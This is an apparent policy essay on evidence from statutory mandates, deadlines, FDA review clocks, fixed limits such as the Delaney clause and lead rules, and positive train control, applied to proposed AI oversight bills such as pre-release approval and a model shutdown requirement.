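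> A rule that ends testing for a category of risk, or that exempts a class of developers, takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. Each chamber shall vote within 60 days after the Agency submits the rule. While Congress considers the rule, the Agency may suspend for up to 180 days any test that it finds useless or dangerous.

The president would have to sign the resolution, or Congress would have to override a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't control an agency's decisions through votes that bypass the president. If Congress does nothing, the old rule stays in place. This clause requires approval only for changes that loosen the rules, which suits people who fear a lenient regulator. Drafters who feared a strict one could require approval for every new test, and a divided Congress would then leave the regulator with only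 the tests it started with.

The clause also relies on Congress to vote on time. Each chamber controls its own procedure, and no court would enforce the 60-day limit. Congress could therefore delay a good change indefinitely, and a test that was merely wasteful would come back into force after 180 days.

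## How tightly bound regulators have performed

Congress has used most of the instruments in those sample clauses on other industries, some of them for decades. The evidence on how well the regulators then performed is uneven. Researchers have counted the rules agencies issued, measured how late they were, and compared new-drug decisions made close to a deadline with other drug decisions. The evidence on fixed limits and required technologies is mostly case histories, which tend to be about laws that went wrong.

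### One word in the statute

The best test of ordering a regulator to act comes from the US Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. Yackee and Yackee (2016, *From Legislation to Regulation*) found 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave the department new power to write rules. They counted a law as an order if it said the secretary "shall" issue a rule, and as permission if it said "may". They looked for a final rule that cited each law.

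| Type of law | Number | Led to at least one final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 72 | 63% |
| Permission | 318 | 36% |
| All | 390 | 41% |

The gap was still about 19 to 22 points after they allowed for other influences, such as divided government and the department's workload.

Orders also brought draft rules sooner. Congress passed 348 of these laws from 1950 on. About half of those that ordered a rule led to a draft within one year, and about 60 percent did within four. Of the laws that only permitted one, under 20 percent led to a draft within two years and about 25 percent within four. Orders produced drafts fastest when Congress stayed interested. With a deadline, hearings before and after the law passed, and the original sponsors and majority still in place, the estimated chance of a draft within a year was about 30 percentage points higher than for an order with ordinary attention.

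The low rate of rulemaking when Congress only permitted a rule isn't necessarily a failure, since the department was free to decide that no rule was needed. Its failure to issue a rule for more than a third of the orders is harder to excuse. Some orders went unanswered for 20 years or more while the department kept issuing optional rules, which suggests that a shortage of staff wasn't the only cause. Yackee and Yackee can't tell whether the department disagreed with those orders or whether later members of Congress had stopped wanting the rules. An order evidently makes a regulator more likely to act, but the study recorded only whether a rule appeared, not how good it was.

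*Working with Statutes* (2025) draws on 39 interviews with political appointees and career staff at eleven federal agencies. The officials said they were loyal mainly to the statute and their agency's mission, more than to the current Congress or president, and they saw adapting old laws to new technology as part of their job. This is mildly reassuring about how officials use broad mandates, but they had volunteered to be interviewed, and people rarely say they neglect the law.

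### Dates for writing rules

Statutory deadlines speed up rulemaking, but agencies still miss them by more than a year on average. The standard figures come from *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008), as reported in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025). About 8 percent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and a deadline shortened the process by around 100 days on average. Agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for significant rules.

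The EPA similarly missed 256 of the 338 deadlines, or 76 percent, that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act set for it. At the Interior Department, a deadline raised the estimated chance that a law would ever lead to a final rule from 39 to 60 percent. That result is shaky because only 27 of the 390 laws had a deadline and the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Some deadlines were never realistic. Dodd-Frank called for more than 400 rules within a year, but by May 2023 agencies had written 224, some of which were not yet final. According to Open Casebook, when campaigners complained about late food safety rules, the FDA argued that issuing them in stages was better than issuing bad rules quickly.

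Courts can do little about late rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that they dismiss suits to force a rule that the law merely permits. If the law requires a rule by a certain date, courts can order the agency to issue it, but they usually just set a new date, and they won't write the rule themselves. They also rarely go easier on rules written in a hurry. Of the 103 federal appeals decisions Wu found that discussed both a statutory deadline and whether an agency's reasoning was adequate, only 2 suggested any leniency because of the deadline. Missing a deadline is therefore usually less risky for an agency than rushing, because a court will probably just set a new date for a late rule but could throw out a rushed one entirely.

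Wu proposes lighter court review as a reward for agencies that meet their deadlines. She thinks this would suit an agency that shares Congress's aims but lacks staff, and would be a mistake for one that opposes those aims. After an AI incident, legislators might well not know which kind of agency they were dealing with.

The July FRONTIER Act would give an official 180 days to set safety-plan requirements. If the official were late by the average 386 days, the requirements would arrive about 19 months after the bill became law, and some of the evidence behind them could be out of date.

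### A clock for every drug

The FDA has a different kind of deadline, which applies to each new drug. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return it aims to decide nearly all applications within a set time. The goal was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to 10, for the rest. No law requires the FDA to meet these goals, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees by missing them. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

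In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether approving drugs this quickly led to more safety problems. They compared drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs approved under the same system. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later gave it a "black box" warning, the strongest kind a label can carry, or if it came off the market for safety reasons. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent had such problems, against 3 percent of the others.

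After the FDA found mistakes in the data, Carpenter published a correction in July, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarizes. The new figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed some too. The gap between the two groups hardly changed in percentage points, but the ratio fell from nearly fivefold to threefold. The corrected percentages amount to only about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others, so a few warnings can change the result substantially.

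*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later and longer study, first examined timing, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new system, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and that chance had dropped about twelvefold by the eighth month. For ordinary drugs, the chance of approval peaked in month 12 when the goal was 12 months, and in month 10 after the goal became 10 months. Neither peak existed before 1992. This is strong evidence that deadlines affect the timing of a regulator's decisions.

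They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm from rushing occurs at the end of a review, when staff consult outside experts and settle the wording of the label. FDA staff complained of this problem in a 2003 government survey. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. It is unclear whether drugs approved near a deadline were less likely to go before a committee than the rest, because only one of two statistical models showed a significant difference.

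Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the 2012 study's data contained clear errors and its models left out obvious influences. After correcting both, they found that the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so neither side was neutral. The drugs still undecided as a deadline approached may also have been harder cases that would have caused more safety problems anyway. The bunching of approvals is well established, while the harm from it is plausible but unproven. Any harm has to be weighed against the benefit to patients who got useful drugs about a year earlier.

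Approval of AI models before release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, would be the closest equivalent to drug review. The FDA received the 337 drugs over about 14 years, or roughly 24 a year. A regulator overseeing a handful of AI developers might have a similar caseload, but it would have much less money. The FDA spent about $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, about half of it from companies' fees, compared with CAISI's $10 million a year. A fixed review period without fees would probably produce the bunching without the faster, better-staffed reviews that came with it at the FDA.

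### The threat of a total ban

The hammers Wu describes have quite different defaults. Under a 1990 food labeling law, the FDA's draft rules would become binding if the agency did not finish them within 24 months. A transportation spending law withheld part of some offices' budgets until they issued a rule.

The most ambitious hammers were in the hazardous waste amendments of 1984. By then Congress had little faith in the EPA, and it phased in a ban on burying untreated hazardous waste. If the EPA set treatment standards in time, companies could treat the waste and then bury it. If it didn't, the ban would apply in full to the most dangerous groups of waste and, from May 1990, to all other hazardous waste.

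| Waste | Date set by Congress | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Rule ready on time |
| Liquids with cyanide, heavy metals, strong acids and similar wastes | July 8, 1987 | Rule ready on time |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 8, 1988 | Rule on time, but no standards for some wastes |
| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Rule on time, but no standards for some wastes |
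| Last third | May 8, 1990 | Rule ready on time |

The EPA finished all five rules by their deadlines, though some were published a few weeks later. If it had set no standard for a waste in the first two thirds of the schedule, a milder default let companies keep burying that waste in modern landfills if they certified that no practical treatment existed.

The EPA had done much worse without a hammer provision. The original hazardous waste law of 1976 gave it 18 months to write the main rules, but it issued them in May 1980, about two years late and after a lawsuit. The comparison isn't quite fair, since by 1984 the EPA had a working program to build on. Still, meeting all five deadlines is remarkable next to its record on clean air.

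The threat worked because it fell on the industry. Chemical companies that would normally have fought for delay had a reason to help the EPA finish, because otherwise they would have no legal place to put their waste. But speed somewhat reduced the quality of the rules. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the last rule, including some of its provisions on diluting waste instead of treating it. Congress has rarely used hammers, and Yackee and Yackee found none in the 390 laws they studied.

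### No cancer risk, however small

In 1958 Congress passed a law on food additives with a clause named after James Delaney, a New York congressman. Under the clause, no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. The FDA could judge whether a test was appropriate, but once it accepted that a substance caused cancer at any dose, it could not consider how small the risk was.

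The clause became stricter in practice over the years, although its wording did not change. Chemists in the 1950s could detect traces of a substance in parts per million, and later instruments could detect parts per billion and then parts per trillion. Toxicologists also tested far more chemicals on animals. A ban that legislators had expected to apply to a few dangerous additives came to apply to many substances that posed tiny risks.

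In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, because rats fed a diet of up to 5 percent saccharin had developed bladder tumors. Diabetics, dieters and the soft drink industry protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label. It repeatedly renewed the suspension. Scientists later concluded that the tumors came from a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

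The FDA also tried to interpret the clause flexibly. In 1986 it approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, because it estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for one dye and one in nine million for the other. A federal appeals court accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled in 1987 that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks.

The clause did the most harm with pesticides. It applied to residues that built up in processed food, while a looser rule that weighed costs and benefits governed residues on raw crops. The National Research Council concluded in 1987 that this split kept out some newer pesticides safer than the old ones farmers kept using. It recommended a single standard of negligible risk for all pesticides in all foods. Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996, nine years after that recommendation and 38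 years after the clause became law.

The clause could force the FDA to ban a harmless dye, but it did not always make the agency act. In 1990 the FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics because it caused tumors in rats. It left the same dye in food for another 35 years, until it granted a petition from consumer groups in January 2025. Food makers had until January 2027 to comply.

### Lead in toys, and in dirt bikes

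Millions of Chinese-made toys with lead paint came off American shelves in 2007. Congress responded in August 2008 with a consumer product law, which the House passed 424 to 1. The law made the industry's toy standard compulsory, cut the lead allowed in paint and, for the first time, limited lead in every accessible part of products made mainly for children 12 or under. The limit for those parts was 600 parts per million from February 2009 and 300 from that August, with 100 to follow in 2011 if technically feasible.

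The limits covered goods already in shops and warehouses. They also covered brass fittings on children's instruments, rhinestones on clothes, the ink in old picture books, and the brake levers and valve stems of small dirt bikes. Second-hand shops couldn't be sure a child's coat was legal without knowing what the zipper was made of.

Congress allowed exceptions to its limit on lead in children's products, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission could grant one only if contact with the product would not cause the body to absorb "any lead". Almost no metal product that a child touches can meet that test. In 2009 the commission refused an exception for children's off-road vehicles, then announced that it wouldn't enforce the limit against them, partly because children might otherwise ride heavier adult machines. The strict test kept the commission from granting a reasonable exception, so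 it had to choose between an absurd result and ignoring its own statute, which is the worst kind of discretion for a regulator to have.

The commissioners asked Congress for more flexibility in January 2010. In August 2011, after a 421 to 2 vote in the House, Congress exempted off-road vehicles and most used goods, kept a looser limit for bicycles, and allowed exceptions for parts that need some lead and pose no measurable health risk. These changes came three years after the original law, and probably came that quickly only because its mistakes annoyed libraries, thrift stores and parents as well as manufacturers.

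The limit on lead in paint was just as rigid but caused far less trouble. Lead paint on toys was the harm that had frightened people, legislators could describe it exactly, and manufacturers could switch to other paint. Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 38 in 2012, and only three of the 38 involved lead. The other limit failed more because it covered thousands of products that nobody in Congress had thought about than because it was a fixed number.

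A fixed rule for AI can become stricter or weaker than legislators intended as technology changes. A ban on any model that gives *any* help to someone building a biological weapon would work like the Delaney clause, which banned food additives found to cause cancer. Better tests would find that nearly every capable model gives a little help, as a good chemistry textbook does. A fixed threshold for computing power would catch less and less as training becomes more efficient.

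### Twelve years to stop a train

Positive train control is a system of radios, track equipment and on-board computers that stops a train if the engineer doesn't. US accident investigators had been asking for something like it since 1970, but in 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, told Congress that the safety benefits alone would not justify the cost.

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had been texting. Less than five weeks later, President Bush signed a rail safety law that required train control systems by December 31, 2015, on lines that carry passengers and on major freight lines that carry certain toxic chemicals. Congress described what the systems had to prevent, such as collisions and speeding derailments, and left the engineering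 to the railroads.

The regulator still had to estimate the costs and benefits, though it could no longer act on the result. In 2010 it estimated 20-year costs of $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion and safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, or about $20 in costs for each dollar of safety benefits. The estimate left out possible efficiency gains, which the railroads doubted would occur.

Most railroads weren't close to ready by 2015. They needed radio frequencies, thousands of new antennas, and equipment that would work when one company's train ran on another's track. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals on January 1 rather than break the law. In October Congress gave them three more years, and up to two beyond that for railroads that had made enough progress. The system was running on all 57,536 required miles at the end of December 2020, 12 years after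 the law, and had cost the industry roughly $15 billion.

People died in the meantime in accidents that investigators said train control would have prevented, including eight in Philadelphia in May 2015 and three in Washington State in 2017. The mandate made railroads install a system that the regulator thought poor value, and kept them working on it after the anger over Los Angeles had gone. A regulator free to choose probably wouldn't have done either. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether one thinks Congress or the regulator should decide how much a life saved on the railways is worth. If the money could have saved more people at road crossings, where far more die, spending it on train control was a mistake, however well the system works.

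Like this law, the AI Kill Switch Act would require a capability and leave the engineering to companies. A developer could probably build a way to shut down models on its own servers in months, because the system wouldn't have to work with dozens of other companies' equipment. But the Act could run into the same problem this law did in 2015, when a few companies that the country couldn't do without told Congress they would stop operating, and Congress postponed the deadline.

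### Many committees, one president

Legislators can also try to bind a regulator by watching it closely. In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) tested whether having more overseers increases control over an agency. They used a 2007–2008 survey in which about 2,400 federal executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their agency's policy. They compared executives who dealt with one or two committees to those who dealt with many, both across agencies and within the same agency.

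Congress had less influence relative to the White House where more committees shared an agency. Those committees ask the agency for different things, while the president sends one set of instructions. Each committee also has less reason to master the subject when others may get the credit. More committees may still benefit their members, since each can hold hearings and be seen to act.

These are officials' impressions from the end of one presidency. Agencies with many committees also tend to have sprawling jobs, which the comparisons within agencies only partly account for. The clearest case is the Department of Homeland Security, which has answered to around 100 committees and subcommittees and would have the power to shut down models under the kill switch bill. A testing body in the Commerce Department would have fewer overseers, but two House committees, Science and Energy and Commerce,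 already take an interest in AI. Since the president can now dismiss the heads of most regulators, Congress would find it especially hard to compete with him for influence if it split the work among several committees.

### Competence, instrument by instrument

The table compares these results with the four marks of a competent regulator. A dash means none of this evidence is relevant to that mark.

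| Instrument | Uses current evidence | Corrects errors | Attracts expert staff | Acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to write a rule | – | – | – | Better |
| Date for writing a rule | – | – | – | Slightly better |
| Deadline for each product | Probably worse | Disputed | Better, through fees | Better |
| Hammer | – | Some errors left to the courts | – | Much better |
| Fixed limit | Worse | Much worse | – | Better for lead paint, mixed for additives |
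| Required technology | Worse | Worse | – | Late, but finished |
| Many committees | – | – | – | – |

Tight control mostly made regulators act sooner, but fixed limits and required technologies mostly made them worse at revising their decisions. Almost no one has measured how control affects staff. The FDA is the exception, but its deadlines came with funding, so its experience can't show whether deadlines alone attract or repel experts. Gailmard and Patty's theory that experts leave when they lose discretion is a good one, but these cases don't test it well.

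Laws that order a regulator to act should work for AI almost as they do elsewhere, because their effect depends on courts and committees rather than on the technology. Legislators can require a regulator to set standards by changing "may" to "shall", without writing technical requirements into the law. Emergency powers are harder to make mandatory. Few people would want a law saying that an official "shall" halt a model unless it also said exactly when, and legislators can't yet describe those conditions well.

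Hammers would work less well for AI than they did for hazardous waste. Thousands of companies produced hazardous waste, so they couldn't easily unite to get the ban lifted. The few leading AI developers could jointly ask Congress for an extension, as the railroads did, or slow the rule by arguing over every test if the default suited them. The default in the July FRONTIER Act is a weak threat because it would only make developers publish their plans. A 90-day wait before each release would be a much stronger threat, so companies would work harder to remove it.

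One advantage of regulating only a few firms is that Congress can more easily find out what a law would cover. The lead law failed largely because Congress didn't know it was regulating products as varied as zippers and dirt bikes. In a single week of hearings, a committee could ask every leading AI developer how a proposed clause would affect its models. The answers would be self-interested, but Congress would know which products the clause covered.
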